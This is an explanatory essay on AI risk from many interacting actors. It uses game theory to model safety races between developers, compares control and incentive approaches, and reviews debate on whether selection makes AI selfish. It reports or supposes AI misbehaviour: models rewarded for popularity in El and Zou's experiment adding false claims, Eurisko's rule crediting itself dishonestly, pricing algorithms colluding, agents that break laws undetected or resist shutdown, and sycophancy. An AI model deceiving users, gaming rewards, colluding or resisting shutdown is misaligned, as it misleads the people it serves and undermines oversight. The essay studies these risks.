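# AI Risk Among Many Actors: Competition, Conflict and Decentralised Protection

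## Why safe individual systems can still produce a dangerous whole

Most research on AI safety concerns a single AI system and the people it serves. Its central problem is alignment, which means getting a system to act on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. A newer body of research covers what happens when many AI systems, and the companies, states and people behind them, respond to one another. Any party that makes choices in such a situation is an actor, including governments, firms, people using AI, and AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on the world through tools. Interactions between actors can cause harm even when every system does what its owner wants.

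*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Suppose two people own such assistants and both want to eat out on Saturday. Each assistant serves its owner faithfully by reserving every table it can find. By Saturday the restaurants are fully booked but mostly empty, and people without such an assistant can't get a table.

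Better alignment does not settle this. If Ana and Ben both want the last table at the one good restaurant, improving their assistants will not seat them both, and an assistant that gave way would serve its owner worse. The hoarding causes a separate, avoidable loss. Ana, Ben and everyone else would do better if each assistant held a single booking, but neither assistant has a reason to stop hoarding while the other continues.

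The same structure appears at higher stakes among national governments, each of which prefers that its own citizens come first, as *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) notes. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) concludes that aligning AI with "human values" in the abstract misdescribes the task, since the people a system serves or affects have conflicting interests. Hammond and colleagues go further, arguing that capable, aligned agents can together produce disastrous outcomes even when their objectives are very similar. They concede that if the principals are deeply opposed, agents aligned with them can do little to improve matters. But they argue that zero-sum situations seem fairly rare and that many conflicts draw in people who mean well, so better outcomes are possible in those cases.

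### Two companies and a table of numbers

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the problem precise. Suppose companies A and B are about to release competing AI products, and each can either test fully or cut testing short. The table below gives each company's payoff (how much it values the result), with A's first. The numbers are invented, and for now only their ranking matters.

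| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cuts testing | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests fully, A gets 3 by testing and 5 by cutting, because cutting lets it reach customers first. If B cuts, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by cutting. An actor's best reply is the choice that gives it the most, given what the other does. Cutting is A's best reply to either choice by B, which makes it A's dominant choice. B faces the same numbers, so both cut and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by testing. A company that went back to full testing by itself would drop from 1 to 0. Game theorists call a set of choices an equilibrium if no actor gains by changing its own choice alone, and both companies cutting is the only equilibrium in this table.

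This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation first tried out on two colleagues in 1950. It is the standard example of a social dilemma, in which each actor's best choice leaves all of them worse off than joint restraint would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. Neither player needs to be malicious, misinformed or even suspicious of the other.

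In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) apply a table of this form to AI companies. They define cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, so two companies can cooperate and still compete over everything else. They assume that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, and they warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help to make them so, but the assumption lets them examine something close to a worst case.

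If large customers leave a company that cuts testing for a fully tested rival product whenever one is on sale, the payoff for cutting alone falls from 5 to 2, while the other payoffs stay the same.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A cuts testing | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company now does best by testing if the other tests, but still does best by cutting if the other cuts. The table has two equilibria, and both companies prefer the one where they both test. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Restraint is stable as long as each company expects it from the other.

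Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will test. A's average payoff is 3p from testing and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from cutting, so testing is better once p exceeds one half. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together, while either can be sure of 3 by leaving to hunt hare, so a hunter should stay with the stag only if more than 75 per cent confident that the partner will stay too. Trust can therefore change the best choice in an assurance game, but not in a single prisoner's dilemma, where no value of p makes testing worthwhile.

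Askell and colleagues use this arithmetic to identify five changes that make restraint more attractive: more confidence that the rival will hold back (a higher p), a larger reward when both do (the 3), a smaller loss from holding back alone (the 0), a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (the 5), and a worse result when nobody holds back (the 1). In the second table, the departing customers reduced the gain from exploiting a careful rival.

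Much of the argument about AI competition is over which payoff table applies. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models a contest between states to build artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other did because the technology is so dangerous. Someone who doubts the danger will assign different payoffs and may well end up with a prisoner's dilemma instead.

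Looking at one round alone can also mislead. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players get 2 each per round and two safe players get 1 each, so a single round contains no dilemma because both do better by playing unsafe. But unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance that they avoid that loss. Once the accumulated risk passes about 13 per cent, both would have done better to play safe throughout, even though the unsafe move still looks better in every round.

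### Repetition, observation and penalties

Companies and states usually meet more than once, and this can sustain restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma if they don't know which meeting will be the last. If both know that they will play exactly ten rounds, they have no future cooperation to protect in the tenth, so both will cut testing. Knowing this, they will also cut it in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Suppose instead that another round may always follow, and that B tests until A cuts testing once, then cuts it in every later round. With the numbers in the first table, A gets 3 a round by testing throughout, or 5 now and 1 in every later round by cutting. Testing gives A a higher expected total as long as the chance of a further round, which game theorists call the shadow of the future, stays above one half.

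B's rule is harsh, and gentler ones can work better. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments between computer programs that played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, won the first tournament. It also won the second, whose 63 entrants all knew the results of the first. Still, repeating the game makes cooperation possible but does not make it the likely outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as is almost any mixture of cooperation and defection.

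Cooperation also requires each side to see what the other did, and a company's testing is hard to judge from outside. Askell and colleagues add that it may be unclear what counts as breaking an agreement on responsible development, and that a company may underinvest in safety without meaning to. A rival that cannot tell an accidental lapse from a deliberate breach may punish the lapse or let the breach go unpunished. A company that intends to cooperate therefore has a selfish reason to be open about its work.

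A regulator can change these payoffs by fining companies that cut testing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cutting gains a company 2 against a careful rival (5 instead of 3) and 1 against a careless one (1 instead of 0). If the average fine (the fine multiplied by the chance of detection) exceeds 2, full testing is each company's best choice whatever its rival does. A regulator that catches half of all offenders therefore has to fine them more than 4. If the average fine is between 1 and 2, each company does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one tests and the other cuts.

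Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to sell untested drugs. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and buyers already make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. They also compare two schemes in which an American industry polices itself. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because it is backed by a government regulator with the power to monitor and punish. This comparison is consistent with the arithmetic, though two schemes are weak evidence.

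The tables show only what the two companies gain and lose. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the actor. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. A company has weak reasons to prevent harm for which it never pays. The problem is worst for the largest harms, because a disaster can cost more than a company and its insurer could pay, and increasing the liability beyond that point adds no deterrence. Externalities also mean that a good result for the players can be a bad one for the public. For example, two firms that escape a price war by fixing prices solve their own dilemma at their customers' expense.

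### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds, by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that want the same thing. Driving on the left is safe if everyone does it, and so is driving on the right, but a road with both kinds of driver is dangerous. (In their own simulations, AI models trained on the American and Indian conventions for letting emergency vehicles pass failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 cases, against 2 of 40 for untrained ones.)

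Conflict, as used here, occurs when agents have different goals that leave room for mutual gain, but they end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Lawsuits, overfished lakes and wars are examples, as are the hoarding by Ana's and Ben's assistants and the situations in both company tables.

Collusion is a problem because the agents cooperate where other people rely on them to compete. For example, German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and where two stations made up the local market, adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28 per cent. A pricing system can learn, without anyone planning it, that matching a rival's high price earns more than undercutting it.

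Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI agents get better at communicating and reasoning. But conflict and collusion come from the agents' incentives, so greater ability may make them worse. For example, a better booking assistant could hoard more restaurant tables.

The same survey names seven risk factors that can cause any of the three: information asymmetries (some agents know what others do not), network effects (a small change spreads through many connected agents), selection pressures (training or competition favours bad conduct), destabilising dynamics (agents' reactions amplify one another), commitment and trust problems, emergent agency (a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has), and multi-agent security (groups of agents make new kinds of attack possible).

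### Controlling systems or changing what actors gain

Ana and Ben's town could respond by requiring every assistant on sale to hold no more than one booking per user, which would restrict what the assistants can do. Alternatively, its restaurants could charge a deposit for each reservation and keep it if the diner cancels, which would make hoarding expensive without restricting the assistants.

Proposals for AI safety divide similarly into control and incentive approaches. The control approach is to train, monitor and limit AI systems, or to give authority over them to a few actors. Complete concentration of authority leads to a unipolar world, in which one actor holds decisive power. The incentive approach is to accept a multipolar world, in which several actors hold comparable power, and try to change what each gains from safe or harmful conduct. Some people also prefer a multipolar world,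 for instance because it would spread power and the benefits of AI more widely.

Akbir's *Why multi-agent safety is important* uses a school analogy to show what control of a single system leaves out. Keeping a child well behaved in a class of one is a different task from doing so in a class of thirty. A child who gets wet in the playground needs to know whether it is raining or a classmate has a water pistol, because only the classmate can be persuaded to stop. Safety methods designed for one system tend to treat other agents like the weather, and they offer few guarantees when those agents are trying to provoke bad behaviour. Concentrating authority would remove the rivals, but safety would then depend entirely on the conduct of the one remaining actor.

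*Institutional AI* (2026) is the most ambitious statement of the incentive approach. It borrows from mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules under which self-interested actors will produce it. It aims for rules and sanctions that make compliance every agent's dominant choice, whatever the agent's own preferences. If this worked, nobody would need to see inside the system. But as the fine in the company example shows, someone must detect violations often enough, the violator must have something to lose, and whoever imposes the penalty must be strong enough to collect it. Among rival states, the last condition may fail. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that no realistic commitment between states can reorder the payoffs when each believes its survival is at stake. If that is right, a treaty cannot turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance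 game, though it can help states trust one another if they are already in an assurance game.

Most proposals combine incentives with direct limits on agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a plan for markets in which AI agents trade with one another, includes rewards for following rules, taxes on externalities, and stakes, which are deposits that an agent or its owner loses if the agent causes harm. It also confines agents to partly sealed environments, gives each one only the access its task requires, caps its capabilities and installs circuit breakers that halt a spreading failure. Combining the two makes sense because each covers for a weakness in the other. A stake is useless if the agent can escape the people who hold it, and an access limit lasts longer when the agent's owner gains nothing by breaking it.

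Early experiments suggest that incentives and safeguards both affect agents' behaviour. In the 5,280 simulated episodes of *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), violations rose when the researchers made an agent's immediate fallback option less rewarding and left it ungoverned. Violations fell to zero when the agent's instructions included written principles, and also when a guard tracked where things had come from. A simpler guard that made only local checks let through 22 violations that the tracking would have stopped.

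## When competition creates value and when it destroys it

The incentive approach is to let rivals keep competing but try to change how they can win. Cooperative competition is rivalry under rules that let an actor win mainly by producing something others value. In destructive competition, actors win by harming rivals, taking from others or shifting risk onto them. Two restaurants on one street might compete by cooking better food, by posting fake reviews of each other, or by pouring grease into a shared drain to save on disposal. The owners want more profit in all three cases, so their motives don't distinguish good rivalry from bad. More useful questions are whether dealings are voluntary, whether outsiders are harmed, whether the effort produces anything or only changes who wins, and whether someone enforces rules against cheating.

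### Consent and outsiders

Someone who pays 25 for a dinner presumably values it at more than 25, and the restaurant would rather have the money than the food and the cook's time. Either could have refused, so the sale is evidence that both gain. A mugging also moves 25 from one person to another, but the victim cannot refuse, and it creates nothing to make up for the loss. Fraud is harder to classify, because a diner who believed a fake review did agree to buy the meal but expected a better one than the restaurant could serve. Consent is good evidence of mutual gain only when people know what they are getting and could go elsewhere.

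A voluntary sale can still hurt people who took no part in it. The grease is an externality because it floods the neighbours' cellars and the restaurant pays nothing for the damage. This test needs care, since almost all competition leaves somebody worse off. If one restaurant cuts its dinner price from 30 to 25 and the other has to follow, the second loses 5 on every dinner, but its diners keep that 5. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, and a law against it would outlaw competition. The flooding is different because nobody gains what the neighbours lose.

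### Effort that only decides who wins

Rivals can also waste a great deal without coercing anyone or harming bystanders. *Efficient Rent Seeking* (Tullock, 1980) models contests for a fixed prize. Suppose a government will grant one licence worth V, and each company's chance of getting it equals its share of total lobbying spending. A company that spends x while the others together spend Y has an expected profit of Vx/(x + Y) − x. This is highest when one more unit of spending adds one unit to the expected prize, so VY/(x + Y)² = 1. With n identical companies, Y = (n − 1)x, so each spends x = V(n − 1)/n².

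For a prize of 100, this works out as follows.

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

The licence is worth 100 whoever wins it, so the lobbying adds no value. If the two rivals each spent 12.5, they would have the same even chance as before and each keep 37.5 on average. But if one spent 12.5, the other could earn more by spending about 23, so the restraint would break down. Adding rivals makes matters worse, because more of them spend money on a fixed prize.

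Sellers who compete on price behave differently. Suppose two of them can each make a product for 60, and customers would pay up to 100. If one asks 90, the other can take the whole market at 89, and the undercutting continues until the price is close to 60. The sellers lose nearly all their profit, as the lobbyists did, but here it goes to their customers. A third seller would add no waste. A seller who learns to make the product for 50 can charge just under 60 and keep almost 10 on each sale, so sellers get ahead by using fewer resources.

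Most real contests fall between these two models. Research teams competing for a prize may duplicate one another's work, but the losers' results can still be useful. A bribe is partly a transfer to the official who takes it, so not all of it is wasted. The waste also depends on how strongly spending affects the result. In a more general version of Tullock's model, each rival's chance depends on its spending raised to a power r, and equilibrium spending is r times what it is in the original. Lowering r from 1 to one half cuts the total spent by two rivals from 50 to 25. Whoever designs a contest can therefore reduce waste by making the outcome depend less on effort. This is sensible for lobbying but would be a mistake for cancer research, where the extra effort is useful.

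In Tullock's model, the prize stays the same size however hard people fight over it. Jack Hirshleifer's *The Paradox of Power* (1991) studies what happens when fighting also shrinks the prize. In a simple version of his model, two parties each divide 100 units of effort between producing and fighting. Their output goes into a common pool, and each party's share of the pool equals its share of the fighting. If neither fought, they would produce 200 and could split it evenly, but either party could then capture everything by putting a single unit into fighting. In equilibrium, each puts 50 units into fighting and 50 into production, so the pool falls to 100 and each gets 50. If shares instead depend on the square of fighting effort, so that small advantages count for more, both put two-thirds of their effort into fighting.

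Being richer does not necessarily help. If one party starts with 150 units and the other with 50, each still puts 50 into fighting, and they still split a pool of 100 evenly. Each ends up with 50, which is as much as the poorer one could have produced alone but only a third of what the richer one could have. Hirshleifer called this kind of result the paradox of power. The weaker side often improves its relative position because it gains more from fighting than from producing. A strong actor may therefore have selfish reasons to support rules that make seizure harder.

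In *Entrepreneurship: Productive, Unproductive, and Destructive* (1990), William Baumol applied a similar idea to ambitious people, arguing that societies differ less in how many such people they have than in what those people find worth doing. An entrepreneur might build a better mill (productive), win a monopoly through connections at court (unproductive), or raise a private army and plunder a neighbour (destructive). Baumol retold a Roman story about an inventor who showed unbreakable glass to the emperor Tiberius, expecting a reward. Tiberius asked whether anyone else knew the secret and, when told that nobody did, had him beheaded so that gold would not lose its value. Baumol's evidence comes from a handful of historical societies, so it is suggestive at best. If he was right, though, changing the payoffs can redirect talent without changing anyone's character. The same could hold for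 companies that build AI and for AI agents that pursue whatever earns the most.

### Rules and referees

In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, the science-fiction writer David Brin (2023) names five arenas in which societies have made rivalry useful: markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. People compete hard in all of them, but under rules that limit cheating. Sprinters who dope risk disqualification, and scientists who invent data risk exposure by rivals. Brin criticises people on the left who dislike competition for overlooking the wealth it creates, and people on the right who dislike regulation for overlooking that cheats ruin unregulated competition. He would extend the model to AIs by rewarding them for exposing one another's faults.

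Brin overstates his case when he calls regulated rivalry the only method that has ever worked. His own arenas show that enforcing the rules is not enough to make competition create value. A lawsuit can follow every rule and still resemble Tullock's contest, with each side hiring more lawyers because the other did. Such spending is worthwhile only to the extent that it helps the court reach a better verdict, just as a candidate's spending is worthwhile only if voters learn something from it. Competitors can also fight for control of the rules and the people who enforce them. As Brin stresses, people who got rich in a market often try to close it to newcomers, which is much more like lobbying for a licence than selling a better product.

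In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed a version of regulated rivalry for software. Programs written by different people would buy and sell processor time, storage and one another's services in open computational markets. A program that did useful work would earn enough to keep running, and one that wasted resources would run out of money. The computer system would prevent theft. A program could not read or overwrite another's memory, and could use only what its owner or a trading partner had given it, so it would have to trade for anything else it needed.

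Miller and Drexler compared this arrangement with natural ecosystems, where an animal can benefit by eating its neighbour. They also discussed Eurisko, an AI program of the early 1980s that improved its own problem-solving rules and gave credit to rules that led to valuable discoveries. One rule gained credit by adding its own name to the list of contributors to other rules' discoveries. This was a form of unproductive entrepreneurship, and it happened because the system gave credit without a customer having to decide whether the contribution was worth paying for.

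A market of this kind protects consent well, at least against theft. Protecting memory cannot stop a program from lying about what it sells, so Miller and Drexler looked to reputation to deal with that. Memory protection also does not help people outside the computer, since two programs can trade voluntarily while one helps the other defraud a pensioner.

### Competition that uses up everything else

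In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described what happens when the rules leave something valuable unprotected. Moloch is his name for the pressure on competitors to give up anything that does not help them win. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns 1,000 dollars a month. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's monthly income by 1 dollar, so when all of them pollute, they earn nothing. A filter costs 300 dollars a month, and if every farm ran one, each would make 700. The farms have no quarrel with one another and all prefer a clean lake, but a farm that switched off its own filter would make 999 dollars while the others dropped to 699.

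The example is a social dilemma like the one between the two AI companies, but Alexander was more interested in where repeated competition leads. Suppose a company finds that it can sell more by giving up something its owners care about, such as honest advertising or time with their families. It grows, and its rivals have to copy it or shrink. Once they have all copied it, no company is ahead, and all the owners have given up something they cared about. The process can then repeat with something else they value, if giving it up would bring an advantage.

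Alexander gave four reasons why this has not already destroyed everything people care about. Many competitors have resources to spare. Physical limits restrain them, since even a slave owner has to let slaves eat and sleep. Companies often have to please customers and workers to make money. And people coordinate, through governments and in other ways, to forbid the worst tactics. He expected technology to weaken the first three reasons. He concluded that only a single powerful guardian of human values, probably a superintelligent AI, could stop the process for good, which would make the world unipolar.

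His argument is strongest where margins are thin and buyers either cannot see what a seller has given up or do not care. Restaurants compete fiercely, but most still keep their kitchens clean because diners notice food poisoning and inspectors can shut them down. Moloch is better understood as a description of competition that fails the tests than as a law about all competition.

### Whether selection makes AI selfish

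Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, extends the argument from companies to the AI systems themselves. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise shape it. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, he concludes that the most influential AI agents are likely to be selfish. He uses "selfish" as biologists do, for behaviour that helps something spread at the expense of others. Such behaviour need not be intentional, as with a parasite.

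To support the first premise, Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require DNA or sexual reproduction, and AI systems seem to meet all three. Companies build different agents for different jobs, developers base new models on old ones, and users copy or imitate the successful ones.

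For the second premise, he compares two agents, one told never to break the law and the other told not to get caught. The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that would be profitable and nobody would notice. A company that uses the second agent will tend to beat one that uses the first, and others will copy the winner. Similarly, an agent embedded in a company's daily operations is harder to switch off than one that isn't, so it is more likely to survive.

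Evolution has also produced kindness, and Hendrycks considers whether the same causes would make AIs kind to people. Animals that meet repeatedly can exchange favours, but an AI far more capable than any human would gain little from exchanging favours with people. Relatives help one another because they share genes, but AIs would be more closely related to one another than to humans. Cooperative groups can beat selfish ones, but a group of only AIs might beat a mixed group slowed down by its human members. Wiser AIs might also be more moral, but this would keep people safe only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. Hendrycks thinks any of these may be true, but does not want the future to depend on all three.

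The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by not breeding from those that bite. Blind selection in the wild usually favours selfishness, but breeders can select for whatever traits they want. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks establishes that selection in the broad sense will occur, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. People still decide which AI systems to copy, sell and retire, and have good reason to get rid of those that fight for control. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that because people select AI for usefulness, a more likely fault than selfishness is sycophancy, with AI flattering its users and confirming their unrealistic beliefs.

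Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army may want an AI that is good at killing. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AIs "went feral" and began copying themselves without human supervision, they would compete to survive. Trying to stamp them out might leave only the ones that are hardest to remove, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria.

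Researchers disagree about how near that is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry responds to the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who think current research is edging towards it. They argue that the comparison with farm animals is too comforting, because breeding cows for milk doesn't affect whether farmers can control them, whereas breeding AI for intelligence does affect whether developers can control it. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. This reply is fairly weak, because a chess program can only play chess. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. *Evolvable AI needs operational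 risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) adds that regulators cannot act on the difference between breeding and open evolution until someone defines measurable thresholds for it.

The breeding analogy seems right about the present, and Hendrycks has not shown that ordinary commercial competition will produce agents that want to dominate people. But competition can do a lot of damage even without such agents. Müller and his colleagues note that markets can select for releasing products quickly over making them safe, and that platforms may select for whatever holds attention. Boudry accepts this and compares the result to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He rightly says the harm comes from people who want profit, but that doesn't make it less serious. Breeders can also select only for traits they can see, and as Hendrycks observes, a product that merely appears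 useful can spread as well as one that is useful.

### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when an audience chooses between AI-written messages. Two small language models with public weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the source. For each source, an audience of 20 characters, all played by another AI model, compared two messages and chose one.

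El and Zou then trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning that had led to them. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the models to predict what the audience members thought of each message. After training on 1,024 sources for each job, the models wrote new messages from another 1,024. A separate AI model checked the new messages for problems, such as misrepresenting a product or adding figures not in the source.

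The table below gives the results for text feedback. If the trained and untrained versions of a model were evenly matched, each would get 50 per cent of the wins.

| Task and model | Contests won by the trained version | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
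| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Added figures | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Added figures | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Added figures | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Added figures | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one example, Llama or Qwen had to sell a sports watch case. The untrained version did not mention what the case was made of. After training on text feedback, the pitch praised its soft, flexible silicone, a material the product description never mentioned. In another example, a post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, while the article put it at at least 78. El and Zou also found more populist language in the campaign statements and more encouragement of dangerous behaviour in the posts. Across the two models and five kinds of problem, nine of the ten combinations got worse.

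El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent), very close to the result with simulated shoppers. El and Zou did not test whether the false claims in particular fooled people.

Some of these increases are small in absolute terms. The largest relative increase, 188.6 per cent more disinformation from Qwen on social media, is a rise from under 2 posts in a hundred to just under 5. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by about 3 pitches in a thousand. The paper's summary gives a 6.3 per cent gain in sales and a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing together, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent, which is less than the spread between repeated measurements.

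Winning did not always require more dishonesty. Llama became more popular on social media while adding fewer figures of its own, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly sold any better. El and Zou did not include a model retrained without the audience's choices, so it is unclear how much of the change came from those choices and how much from retraining itself. When they described audience members by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but added figures in campaign statements did not change on average and encouragement of dangerous behaviour fell slightly.

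So the experiment gives modest support to Alexander and very little to the stronger claim that selection makes AI selfish. It doesn't suggest that the models wanted power. It does show that models told to be honest but rewarded for popularity may become less honest. The simulated audience saw only the two messages and couldn't check them, whereas real customers can return the watch case, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. El and Zou suggest that training on real people might reduce the problem for this reason. It would probably help more with lies that buyers discover soon after the sale than with lies that nobody discovers.

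### A cheaper service that skips its checks

Suppose two companies, Careful and Cheap, sell an AI service that writes software for other businesses. Careful spends 10 on each job, including 2 to check the code for security holes. Cheap skips the checks and spends 8, so it can take the market by charging less than 10. Its customers save money and chose the service freely, and Cheap stole nothing from Careful. At first glance, this looks like the ordinary good result of price competition.

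However, the customers may not know that Cheap skipped the checks. If Cheap claims to have done them, it is committing fraud, and the sale is weak evidence that anyone gained. If it openly sells unchecked code for 8, a customer building a private recipe collection might sensibly accept. That customer then bears a risk they agreed to, and Cheap has found a real saving.

A hospital's patients are in a different position, because they didn't choose the supplier and their records are the ones that leak. Suppose that for hospital software, the skipped checks would have prevented an average of 5 in harm to patients per job. Cheap then saves 2 by imposing a loss of 5 on patients. This competition is destructive, even if every contract is voluntary and Cheap's owners mean no harm. It also puts pressure on Careful, which cannot sell below 10 for long without dropping its own checks, so the same undercutting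 that lowered prices for shoppers now lowers the standard of care across the market. A race between AI developers puts similar pressure on safety work.

But if the checks prevented only 0.5 in harm, spending 2 on them would be a waste, and a rule requiring them would mostly protect Careful from a more efficient rival. Established companies often present their own habits as safety standards. Whether Cheap is cutting waste or compromising safety therefore depends on how much harm the checks prevent, and rivals have an interest in disputing that figure.

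If Cheap had to pay for the harm it caused, its cost for a hospital job would be 13 (8 plus 5), and Careful would win at any price below that. If the harm were only 0.5, Cheap's cost would be 8.5 and it would still win. Price competition would then reward care where care is worth its cost. Taxes on harm are meant to produce this result directly, while safety certificates let buyers see which companies did the checks. Both require someone to estimate the harm. Insurers can do this for leaks that happen every month, because they can count them. It is much harder for a rare disaster, because Cheap could go years without an accident and point to its record as proof that the checks were never needed.

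## How a race between developers wears down safety

AI developers may skip safety checks to save time as well as money. In a race, they benefit from being first, and being careful slows them down. Suppose two companies are equally likely to be first with a new kind of AI system, and being first is worth 100. If one of them drops three months of safety tests, its chance of being first rises from 50 to 60 per cent, which is worth 10. Dropping the tests also adds a 2 per cent chance of an accident that does 1,000 in damage, but the company would bear only 100 of that and strangers would bear the rest. The company gains 10 and expects to lose 2, so it drops the tests, although the total expected damage is 20. Then its rival does the same and their chances return to 50 per cent each, so neither company has gained anything and both products are more dangerous.

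The pressure to cut back on safety tests would disappear if the tests took no time, if second place were worth nearly as much as first, or if the company had to pay for all the damage from an accident.

### Skill, caution and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

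The maximum skill level, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution adds only 1 to its score, which rarely changes the winner. If μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally skilled, so the most reckless one wins, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, perhaps because nobody knows how hard the problem is. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival raises its expected payoff by se, from s(1 − e) to s. But its own AI is less likely to work, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

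With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half. Each then has a 50 per cent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50 per cent chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose full safety, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team facing a fully safe rival could cut its own safety to 0.8, win 68 per cent of the time and raise its expected payoff to 0.54, so mutual caution would not last. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team trims its precautions a little, sees its rivals do the same, and trims them again.

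### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The model's results become more surprising when teams learn about capabilities. The table below shows the probability of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
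| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that knows only its own capability will neglect safety if it is weak, because taking risks is its best hope of winning. A strong team can be more careful and still have a good chance of winning. Disasters therefore come mostly from races in which every team happens to be weak.

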